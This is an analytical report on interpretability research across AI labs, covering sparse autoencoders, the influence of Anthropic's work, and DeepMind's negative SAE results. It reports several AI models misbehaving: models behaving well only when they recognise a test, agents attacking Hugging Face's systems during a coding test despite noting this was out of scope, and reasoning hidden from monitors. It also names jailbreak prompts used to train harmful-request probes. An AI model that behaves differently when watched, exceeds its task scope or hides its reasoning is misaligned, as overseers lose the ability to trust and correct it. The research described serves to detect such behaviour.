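The analysis correctly predicted that Dolci would weaken a model's refusals. Some preferred answers complied with harmful requests because the user had presented them as fiction. The researchers also found faults that nobody would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a group of prompts asking for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The preferred answers contained the scene in detail, the rejected ones were polite refusals, and the trained model complied with such requests enthusiastically.

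Fixing the faults was harder than finding them. The most reliable method changed the training reward to give the model a stronger incentive to refuse harmful requests. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this generally increased refusals and kept much of the improvement in general ability. Results were poorer for four narrower habits, including the pond stories and flattering people who ask nonsensical physics questions. The researchers got a statistically significant reduction in only one of the four, inventing web links on sensitive subjects.

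Goodfire could have observed from Olmo's weights alone that refusals had weakened, but it needed the training data to find the pairs responsible. Other researchers have needed that data too. Ai2 reports that Matlin and Chakraborty chose Olmo 3 to estimate which training documents helped it answer particular test questions, because they could confirm that the model was trained on those documents.

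Ai2 learned about defects in its Dolci dataset from Goodfire's research. Goodfire had a commercial reason to do this work, since it is building the method into Silico, a product for companies that train models. Meta could also learn something about how Llama responds to preference training. But Meta and Alibaba keep most of their training data private, so outsiders who find a fault in Llama or Qwen usually cannot trace it to its source the way Goodfire did with Dolci.

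## Did Anthropic's example prompt its rivals, or would they have done the work anyway?

Anthropic's research clearly affected which methods its rivals used. There is much less evidence that it caused them to start interpretability research, and almost none that it raised their budgets.

### Amodei's claim and the alternative

Anthropic calls its strategy for influencing competitors the "race to the top". In theory, a company that visibly behaves responsibly puts pressure on others to do the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this to interpretability in a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He recalled that Olah's team was one of the company's first and had shared its results publicly, although the work had no commercial application for three or four years. Other companies then began similar research. Amodei thought some were inspired by Anthropic's work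 and others were afraid of looking less responsible.

Amodei also believed that recruitment had helped. Interpretability often attracted people to Anthropic, and he asked new employees to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down. Soon afterwards, he said, "there's interpretability teams elsewhere as well". He accepted that Anthropic had lost a competitive advantage as a result and had to find something else that others weren't doing.

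Amodei did not name these companies or say when they started, so the claim is hard to check. He also had an interest in it, because it makes Anthropic's strategy look successful. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei was still promoting the race to the top in July 2025, when he described Anthropic's interpretability research as a public good.

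The companies may instead have done similar work because they shared a history and had the same problems. Olah had worked at both Google and OpenAI, and some of his colleagues stayed at OpenAI when he left. Researchers at all three companies faced neurons that have several meanings, and could look for solutions in the same older literature. Each company also had its own reasons to understand its models.

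To test these accounts, it helps to ask what a rival would have done without Anthropic's example. If it would have done the same work at the same time, the example made no difference. If it would have done the work later, differently or not at all, the example was a cause. The two accounts predict different things:

| Evidence | If Anthropic's example prompted its rivals | If they would have done the work anyway |
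|---|---|---|
| Timing | They start after an Anthropic result | They start before it, or publish too soon afterwards to be responding |
| Citations | They build mainly on Anthropic's papers | They build mainly on older or independent work |
| Methods | They adapt Anthropic's experiments to their own models | They often choose other methods for the same problems |
| Staff | People from Anthropic start their teams | People who never worked at Anthropic start them |

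Citations are the weakest of these tests, since researchers cite relevant papers whether or not those papers gave them the idea. Timing is more useful, but it requires knowing when a project began, which companies rarely publish.

### Two groups find the same method

SAEs for language models would probably have appeared in 2023 without Anthropic, since the paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out before Anthropic's. One of Cunningham's co-authors, writing soon afterward in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, believed that both teams had been pleasantly surprised to find the other doing similar work.

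| | Cunningham's team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two open models with 6 and 24 layers | A one-layer model that Anthropic apparently trained for the study |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | The MLP layer |
| Training data for the SAEs | About 10 million tokens | About 8 billion tokens |
| Encoder and decoder | Share one set of weights | Have separate weights |
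| Features that stop firing | Left as they were | Reset during training |
| Automatic scoring of features | OpenAI's method, using GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's method, using Claude 2 |

Both teams used the same basic loss, but most of their practical choices differed. If one team had copied the other, more of these details would probably match.

Both projects still drew on *Toy Models*, as Bricken and colleagues pointed out, so Anthropic had helped to set the problem that both teams were trying to solve. The solution came partly from elsewhere, in an interim report on SAEs that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published in 2022. Cunningham's team built on that report. Bricken and colleagues described their own method as similar to Sharkey's, though it is unclear how much they took from him. Bricken's team had tried several classic methods first and chose SAEs partly because they work on very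 large datasets.

Researchers could also have come to the problem without Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues compared their approach to a similar one in a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues, which had applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model before *Toy Models* came out. Without Anthropic's paper, though, other researchers might have taken longer to see why the method mattered.

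OpenAI also had a way of learning about SAEs that did not depend on Anthropic. In their September 2023 paper, Cunningham and colleagues thanked members of OpenAI's interpretability team, including Jeff Wu and Dan Mossing. They also thanked Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's first major SAE paper the following spring. So people who later worked on SAEs at both companies had been in contact with Cunningham's group before Anthropic published its results.

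A commenter on the comparison of the two projects called this a period of multiple discovery, in which "no one team is critical". That is a reasonable conclusion about the basic method, but less so about the largest experiments. Only Anthropic could train SAEs on Claude and only OpenAI could train them on GPT-4, so each of those experiments depended on one company deciding to pay for it.

Researchers kept making the same discoveries at about the same time. An SAE with a weak sparsity penalty activates many features for each token. In spring 2024, teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind both found that training with a weak penalty and limiting the number of active features afterwards can work better than imposing a strong penalty from the start. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in OpenAI's SAE paper that DeepMind had described the result independently.

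Gao and colleagues listed three earlier proposals for fixing SAE coefficients that were too small, including DeepMind's Gated SAE, before adding their own. Several groups had adopted the same penalty, run into the same flaw, and worked on fixing it without needing Anthropic to prompt them. More recently, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that an outside researcher, Chalnev, had independently developed a method closely related to Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

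### Three large releases in ten weeks

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind released their large SAE projects in that order between late May and the end of July 2024. The order is consistent with the others following Anthropic's lead, but OpenAI's results came only two weeks after Anthropic's, and DeepMind had committed to scaling SAEs by April.

The three projects could all have been responses to the papers of September and October 2023. OpenAI published its large SAE eight months after Anthropic's first SAE paper, and DeepMind released Gemma Scope almost ten months after. That is enough time to read a paper, repeat its experiments on a small model and build the software for a large one. OpenAI was already using SAEs by March 2024, when it released the Transformer Debugger. The dates therefore rule out the Claude 3 Sonnet results as the cause, but not Anthropic's earlier work.

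OpenAI's citations suggest that Anthropic's earlier work was important. Gao and colleagues started from Anthropic's SAE design and followed a procedure from its April 2024 update for choosing how long to train an SAE of a given size. They also used the definition of a dead feature from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which was published only two weeks before their own. They must have adopted that definition very late, or learned of it before Anthropic published it.

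It is plausible that Anthropic's rivals would have done the work anyway, because the companies' researchers talked to each other. Trenton Bricken, a lead author on Anthropic's 2023 paper, gave feedback on a draft of OpenAI's. Gao and colleagues also thanked Chris Olah and Adly Templeton of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for discussions. OpenAI's researchers were part of a small community whose members helped one another even when they worked at different companies, rather than simply reading a competitor's papers and trying to catch up.

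The same paper also names Yun, Sharkey and Cunningham alongside Anthropic as earlier users of SAEs on language models. Its central idea, TopK, came from older research, and it cites a 2016 article by Gabriel Goh, one of OpenAI's authors, as an early example of finding features this way. Anthropic's work was the most direct source for the design that OpenAI set out to improve, but it was not the only source for the project.

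In April 2024, Google DeepMind more explicitly credited Anthropic's monthly updates with inspiring its own. Taken literally, this credits Anthropic only for the format, a collection of small results and failed experiments that did not merit a full paper, and not for the team's existence or its decision to study SAEs.

The update shows a wider influence. Three of its seven notes drew directly on Anthropic's work, including one that tried SAEs on a small network from *Toy Models*. The other four covered steering vectors, a way to calculate coefficients without the encoder, automatic labelling with Gemini and software for DeepMind's own systems. The team followed Anthropic closely but also pursued its own questions.

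Anthropic continued to influence DeepMind's team after the team lost confidence in SAEs. When Nanda explained the team's new strategy in December 2025, one of his main examples was Anthropic's use of simple steering to study whether Claude knew it was being tested.

OpenAI also chose methods that Anthropic was not promoting, such as having GPT-4 explain single neurons. It trained sparse models too, which would have been a strange choice if it had only been trying to match Anthropic, since Anthropic had already given up on a related approach.

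### People who changed companies

Neel Nanda is the clearest example of someone taking Anthropic's methods to a rival. He worked with Olah at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2021 paper on attention heads, then did independent research and wrote materials for newcomers to the field. He was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team when the AI safety research podcast AXRP released an interview with him in February 2023.

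DeepMind's interpretability team existed before Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, joined it. He told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that he had expected to be an individual researcher there. The team's leader stepped down a few months later, and Nanda gradually took over. "I kind of ended up running the DeepMind team by accident", he said. He therefore helped to shape the team's research after it was set up. The team's founding date is unknown, so DeepMind may still have created it in response to Anthropic's papers.

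Callum McDougall is a second person who connects Anthropic's circuit tracing to DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2. The reference list in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) names him as a co-author of Anthropic's March 2025 paper on the circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku. By December, he had done most of the work on Gemma Scope 2, which included cross-layer transcoders of the kind Anthropic had used. DeepMind could have built them from the published description, but having someone who had worked on the Anthropic project must have helped.

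More of the known moves went towards Anthropic:

| Person | Earlier work | Later work | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Attention heads at Anthropic, 2021 | Leader of DeepMind's team from 2023 | Away from Anthropic |
| Callum McDougall | Co-author of Anthropic's paper on Claude's circuits, March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 at DeepMind, December 2025 | Away from Anthropic |
| Hoagy Cunningham | Independent SAE paper, 2023 | SAEs at Anthropic by May 2024 | Towards Anthropic |
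| Jan Leike | Head of alignment at OpenAI until May 2024 | Alignment research at Anthropic | Towards Anthropic |
| Jeff Wu | Neuron explanations and SAEs at OpenAI, until 2024 | Natural language autoencoders at Anthropic by May 2026 | Towards Anthropic |
| Dan Mossing | Leader of OpenAI's interpretability team | Natural language autoencoders at Anthropic by May 2026 | Towards Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon | Co-author of OpenAI's study of sparse models, 2025 | Pretraining at Anthropic for four months in 2026 | Towards Anthropic |

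Mossing's move was probably the most damaging to a competitor, because it gave Anthropic someone who knew the details of OpenAI's work. In late 2025, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still listed him as the leader of OpenAI's interpretability team (*Dan Mossing*). The paper on natural language autoencoders, which he co-wrote, lists Anthropic as the only affiliation, confirming that he had moved by May 2026.

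Coxon's case is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic's interpretability team gained little or nothing from his arrival. He co-wrote OpenAI's study of sparse models with five others, but at Anthropic he joined the pretraining team, which carries out the main stage of training a language model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in September 2026 after only four months.

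The moves in the table concentrated expertise at Anthropic more than they spread it to rivals, which lose some of their capacity when an experienced researcher leaves for Anthropic. They support one part of Amodei's account, that Anthropic attracts people who care about this research. But the table covers only people whose names appear on well-known papers, and misses junior researchers and anyone who left the field.

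Training new researchers can spread expertise without a competitor losing staff. By September 2025 Nanda had mentored about 50 people, and the interviewer at 80,000 Hours thought seven of them were working at leading AI companies. Nanda would have passed on to them some of what he had learned at Anthropic. This was an indirect effect of Anthropic's early work, and it depended heavily on Nanda's enthusiasm for teaching.

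### Recruitment, reputation and faulty products

Recruitment could give a company a reason to fund interpretability even if its executives had little interest in the results. Someone who wants to study how large models work internally is unlikely to join a company that has no team doing it. OpenAI's public appeal for interpretability researchers in 2022 fits Amodei's account, but OpenAI did not cite competition with Anthropic as its reason. Amodei is the only source for the claim that Anthropic's recruits persuaded competitors to create teams, and he gave no example.

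Concern for reputation is even harder to detect from outside, because companies rarely admit to acting on it. It should matter most when a company is being criticized. OpenAI published its GPT-4 results in June, three weeks after Leike resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety, so it had an obvious reason to want good news about its safety research. That might explain the timing, but it can't explain why the researchers began the project months earlier. Concern for reputation can therefore affect what a company announces without affecting how much research it does.

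Developers have a reason to do interpretability research regardless of Anthropic's example, because it can help them improve their products. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that making models do what people want is "incredibly commercially useful", and gave false answers and attempts to get around safety training as examples of problems that also hurt sales. In one case at Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations into text and found signs that it had wrongly identified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

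Alibaba used SAE features to address a similar fault in Qwen, which sometimes switched to Chinese unexpectedly. Any company whose model does this has a reason to look for the cause, whatever its competitors are doing. But these examples date from 2026. In November 2024, Amodei said that interpretability still had no commercial application at Anthropic beyond some early tests. Product debugging is therefore a poor explanation for why OpenAI and DeepMind formed teams by 2023, unless they expected the research to become useful much later.

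Nanda told AXRP in 2023 that if interpretability achieved its most ambitious aims, it should clearly help people build better models. He worried that Anthropic's work on induction heads might already have inspired a new model design intended to compete with the usual one. But he thought that scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, had been far more useful to companies building AI. A company interested only in profit would have had better investments than interpretability at the time.

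### Methods, teams and budgets

Anthropic's influence on methods is well established. OpenAI improved an SAE design it took from Anthropic, and DeepMind tested Anthropic's suggestions within months and later adopted its transcoders. Because Cunningham's team had also published work on SAEs, both companies would probably have tried them anyway. Without Anthropic's 2023 paper, though, they would have had less evidence that the method improved with more data, and would probably have taken longer to try it on a large model. Anthropic also used OpenAI's method to score its features and later adopted DeepMind's preferred version of the SAE.

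It is much less clear that Anthropic caused its rivals to create teams. DeepMind was studying AlphaZero before Anthropic published its first interpretability paper. Anthropic's founding at first reduced interpretability research at OpenAI, because Olah, who had led that work, was one of the founders. Had he stayed, OpenAI would probably not have needed to restart it. OpenAI's return to the subject by 2023 could have been a response to Anthropic's progress, but OpenAI also had former members of Olah's team and a safety plan that called for this research. Amodei may know of conversations that would settle the question, but he has not described any.

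The public evidence is too thin to support even a rough estimate of Anthropic's effect on its rivals' interpretability budgets. A company can adopt a competitor's method without spending more, by moving researchers and computing power from other interpretability projects. Gemma Scope, for example, used a lot of computing power, but DeepMind might have used it on a different interpretability project if SAEs had not looked promising. To show that Anthropic increased its rivals' total spending, we would need to know what they planned to spend before they saw its results.

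## Did Anthropic's 2025 call for more investment change anything?

In April 2025, Dario Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that urged other AI developers to put more resources into the field. OpenAI and Google DeepMind continued to publish interpretability research, but neither appears to have cited the essay when committing staff or money. Most of what they released over the next year continued existing work or plans.

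### Why Amodei thought time was short

Amodei traced several problems to the fact that nobody designs a model's internal mechanisms. One was that a model might learn to deceive people or seek power without its developer noticing. Testing its behaviour is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive model could give the right answers. He compared such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. He also said it was hard to prove the danger was real without seeing inside the model, so some people found the theoretical arguments compelling and others laughed at them.

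Other problems were more ordinary. Developers discover jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, only by trying them. Lenders cannot use an opaque model for mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain. A lender needs much less understanding of a model than a developer looking for deception, because the lender has to explain one decision, while the developer needs confidence that it has missed nothing.

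Amodei hoped for a scan that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model, as an MRI helps a doctor diagnose disease. He bet "strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. His main evidence was Anthropic's progress with features and circuits. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and others tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but the exercise does not show that they needed the tools.

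Amodei wanted developers to keep the scan separate from training, so he advised them to be very hesitant about training commercial models directly on interpretability results. If a developer penalises a model whenever a deception feature is active, the model could reduce the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way that the feature no longer detects, and the scan would look clean in both cases.

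Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Even his most hopeful forecast for the scan was five years from the essay, in April 2030, which could be more than two years too late. He called this a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

Anthropic's own goal had an earlier date than Amodei's longer forecast. It wanted interpretability to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) led with this deadline the day after the essay appeared. Amodei did not explain how the goal fitted with his forecast, but detecting most problems is presumably a lower standard than a full scan of a very advanced model.

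### What he asked others to do

Amodei encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to allocate more resources to interpretability, without suggesting an amount. He added that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations, and that competitors who disliked that prospect should invest too. This was a weak threat, since by his own account the research had almost no commercial use in late 2024.

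Amodei wrote that Anthropic was itself "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups in the field. VentureBeat reported in June 2025 that the company had taken part in a $50 million investment in Goodfire. Neither Amodei nor VentureBeat said how much Anthropic was spending.

He told academics and independent researchers that they could do much of the work without huge computing resources. He especially wanted neuroscientists to join, because data is much easier to collect from artificial neurons than from biological ones. He was also concerned by reports that ICML, a major machine learning conference, had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what looked like a pretext.

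Amodei proposed that governments make developers disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want governments to require scans, because nobody yet knew what such a law should demand. He also supported controls on exporting AI chips to China. If the controls gave democratic countries a lead of one or two years, those countries could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

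In a footnote, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down even within democracies, and compared the attempt to trying to "stop a freight train with your toe". This doubt weakened the last argument, because a lead gives interpretability more time only if the companies that hold it are willing to wait.

### Supporters and critics

Neel Nanda of DeepMind was one of the people Amodei most needed to persuade. Writing in a personal capacity in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he supported continued investment but doubted that interpretability would produce highly reliable safeguards, though he had once believed it could. He now thought that people who made that case were holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either, because its tools make errors and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have overlooked it.

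Nanda still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it might catch problems that other methods miss. For example, if a behavioural test and a probe each miss a fifth of the dangerous cases, and their errors are unrelated, only one case in 25 escapes both. He also qualified his pessimism, because he felt he could not predict what would happen if large numbers of advanced AI systems did the research, which he thought could well happen before superintelligence.

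Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat that interpretability was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. A developer can filter a model's answers, for example, without knowing how the model produced them. A filter can block a dangerous recipe, but it is less useful against a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test.

Other critics accused Anthropic of speeding up the race that Amodei was warning about. He had opened the essay by asserting that nobody could stop the technology, which they called a convenient belief for the head of an AI company. His defenders replied that he could hold it sincerely and that other people had argued for it at length. Also, if Anthropic stopped, its competitors would probably continue, and its own researchers would lose access to some of the most capable models. But this defence works only if Anthropic's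 presence does not speed up its competitors, and Amodei offered no evidence about that.

Three weeks after the essay, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that the mechanistic approach itself had failed. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they called for developers to scale it down. Their theoretical argument was that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If an explanation that short could cover the rare cases, they suggested, developers could have built a far smaller model in the first place.

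They also reviewed the field's record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, so they could not have reflected what the model had learned.
- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT. The pattern vanished when they used a different dataset.
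- DeepMind spent months on its study of Chinchilla and only partly explained how the model answers multiple-choice questions.
- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Saliency maps, for example, are not part of mechanistic interpretability. The compression argument is a strong objection to explaining a whole model, but a safety team may need to answer only one question about it.

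Anthropic answered such a question later in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment on the company's existing tests, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

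That result counts against the claim by AI Frontiers that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent", but it gives much less support to Amodei's full scan. Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns across many neurons without tracing circuits. Steering vectors are one of its tools, so the Claude experiment favours their practical advice, although Hendrycks had a stake in the comparison because he had worked on representation engineering himself.

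Amodei had also predicted that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI was dangerous. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could convince others with evidence from inside a model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while they were supposed to be solving a coding test. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote written reasoning that investigators found, in which one agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then decided to continue because its peers were doing the same. Investigators could read this reasoning without any interpretability tools.

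In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models.

### The year before and the year after

If Amodei's appeal had a large effect, other companies should have become more active after April 2025. Their known publications and releases did increase slightly.

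| Developer | May 2024 to April 2025 | May 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAEs for GPT-4; study of activation monitoring | Persona features; weight-sparse models; method for tracing misaligned answers |
| Google DeepMind | JumpReLU SAEs; Gemma Scope; disappointing results with SAEs | New research strategy; Gemma Scope 2 |
| Alibaba | None known | Study of language features; Qwen-Scope |
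| Meta | None known | Study of reasoning errors using circuit tracing |

OpenAI and DeepMind released their large SAE projects eight to ten months after Anthropic's first SAE paper. If responses to Amodei's essay took about as long, they would appear between December 2025 and February 2026.

OpenAI published its persona study in June 2025, almost certainly too early for the essay to have influenced it. Its paper on sparse models came out in November, so the essay could have helped that project win support or extra computing power, but there is no sign that it did. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, lists interpretability as part of OpenAI's Safety Systems group. That confirms that OpenAI still had people working on the subject, but not that it had added any.

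DeepMind had lowered the priority of SAEs in March, before Amodei asked it to do more. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that over the past year they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly. Amodei had hoped that the ambitious work would lead to his scan. Gemma Scope 2 came out the same month, but it extended a collection that DeepMind had begun before the essay.

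Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 influenced DeepMind's team more clearly than the essay did. The team treated the experiment as an example to follow. Nanda's post in May was the most direct response to the essay from anyone at DeepMind. The essay and the discussion around it had inspired him to write the post, mainly to disagree.

The two newcomers, Meta and Alibaba, are also doubtful cases. Meta's study relied on circuit-tracing software from Anthropic's fellows, which is a more likely influence than an appeal for investment. Alibaba's researchers published their study of language features in July 2025, less than three months after the essay. Amodei is unlikely to have meant his appeal for Alibaba, since he wanted export controls to keep China behind. Alibaba also went against his advice about training when it penalised SAE features to stop Qwen from slipping into Chinese, although slipping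 into Chinese is a far less serious fault than deception.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpretability as a strategic priority, according to the Longterm Wiki. The plan came three months after Amodei's essay, but the timing alone does not show that the essay influenced it. Amodei had asked governments for disclosure rules and export controls, not research funding.

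According to VandeHei and Allen, every leading developer had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing by September 2026. They did not say when the companies had created these teams, and their description could include people who only test behaviour. Amodei had already written in April 2025 that several major AI companies had interpretability teams. VandeHei and Allen's account is therefore weak evidence that his essay led to new teams.

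### What happened to the 2027 goal

The 19 October 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's public list of safety targets, did not include the goal of detecting most model problems. But Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses Claude's alignment. All its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, included evidence from this research.

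In the same update, Anthropic retired its alignment goal, which was about keeping Claude's behaviour in line with the document that sets out its intended character. The company said it wanted to reflect on which goals were most effective. The retired goal had a deadline of 1 October 2026 and was separate from the one in Amodei's essay, so retiring it does not mean that Anthropic abandoned the essay's goal.

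It would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met that goal. Amodei did not define a "problem" or say how many would count as "most", and nobody has a complete list of a model's faults to check against. Researchers can plant faults in a model and count how many their tools find, but a tool that finds nine out of ten planted faults might do much worse on faults that arise naturally, especially if the model has learned to hide them.

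Anthropic had made some progress. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from May and June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's researchers found this with the company's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. They did so before the model was released, as Amodei had wanted developers to do.

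Even so, the company's safety researchers did not suggest that reliable detection was close. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones. On 3 December, less than a month before 2027, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team was already using some of its tools to monitor Claude, but did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

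## Why did Google DeepMind turn away from sparse autoencoders?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team made research on SAEs a lower priority. SAEs had done worse than linear probes on a practical safety task, and other researchers were reporting similarly disappointing results. Nothing DeepMind published with the decision suggests that it cut the team's staff or budget.

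The team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs, and Nanda later said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. Researchers could measure how accurately an SAE rebuilt a model's activations, but they could not check whether it had found the right features, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. The team therefore compared SAEs with a simple method on a task that would matter to someone with no interest in SAEs.

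### Harmful requests in disguise

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to answer it.

The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests to disguise them. They also put harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. To see whether a probe had learned to recognise harmful intent and not just particular jailbreaks, they tested it on new sources, jailbreaks and tasks:

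| | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca | Harmful requests from AdvBench, harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | The "AIM" prompt, two role-play prompts and an optimised string of characters | The "evil confidant" prompt and one by a jailbreaker known as Pliny |
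| Innocent tasks | Count the words, or ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat the text in capitals, or find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 for training and 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The linear probe could use all the activations at one point in layer 20. The SAE probes could use only $k$ features, with $k$ between 1 and 50. One way the researchers chose these was to compare each feature's average value on the two kinds of request:

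$$d_i = \left|\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(f_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(f_i)\right|$$

If a feature for weapons averages 0.8 on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones, the difference $d_i$ is 0.7. The probe uses the $k$ features with the largest differences and learns a weight for each.

The team expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can pick up any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones such as punctuation. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do that.

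Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the SAE probes. The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. With about 20 features, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar data.

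The researchers suspected their SAEs were at a disadvantage because DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text rather than the model's own conversations. They trained new SAEs on conversations and gave the old ones extra training. Both changes helped by similar amounts, but extra training closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

### Why the SAE probes failed

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE, using all its features, and measured how far the AUROC fell:

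| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE with extra training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar data, a fall of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, instead of one in 1,000. The loss is barely noticeable on familiar data, so a developer who tested only on familiar data would probably miss it.

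Smith and colleagues suggested four other explanations, and guessed that several were true at once:

- **Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.** In that case, even a perfect SAE would not help a probe that can use only a few features. It may also be a vague concept that depends on the values of whoever labels the requests, but then it is surprising that the linear probe did so well.
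- **The features may be noisy.** A feature can fire weakly on unrelated text or fail to fire when it should. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a feature for words that start with E, except "elephant". If the SAE already has an elephant feature, leaving "elephant" out of the E feature means one fewer active feature. But a probe that relies on the E feature will then miss elephants.
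- **Some features may be missing.** The probe then has to approximate the missing concept with whatever features the dictionary has.
- **The SAE may represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones.** A probe would then have no reason to prefer the meaningful ones.

The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because better SAEs could fix noisy or missing features, but not the mismatch between a complicated concept and a probe that can use only a few features.

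The SAEs had also helped the linear probe win. While inspecting the features that best separated the two datasets, the researchers found one for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting them. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without the SAEs, they might never have noticed the problem, and the linear probe would probably have done worse on unfamiliar data.

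### What the team stopped doing

The team stopped prioritising research on how SAEs work and how to improve them. It planned to study how further training changes a model internally, as well as models that researchers deliberately train to deceive and models that reason before answering. It would still use SAEs as a tool, especially to explore unexplained failures, and might return to the research if someone solved some of the main problems.

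Smith and colleagues wrote that their experiment alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models, removing dangerous knowledge and detecting deception. The few successes were mostly in narrow or artificial settings. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they outperformed other methods. It suspected that the whole field had put too much effort into them.

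The same post still included an improvement to SAEs. DeepMind's usual penalty depends on how often features fire on average, so it is the same for two features that each fire on 10 per cent of tokens as for one that fires on 20 per cent and one that never fires. The researchers added a term based on the square of each feature's frequency. The squares add up to 0.02 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so the new term discourages features that fire very often, which were the main weakness of the JumpReLU design. DeepMind used a similar penalty in Gemma Scope 2 that December.

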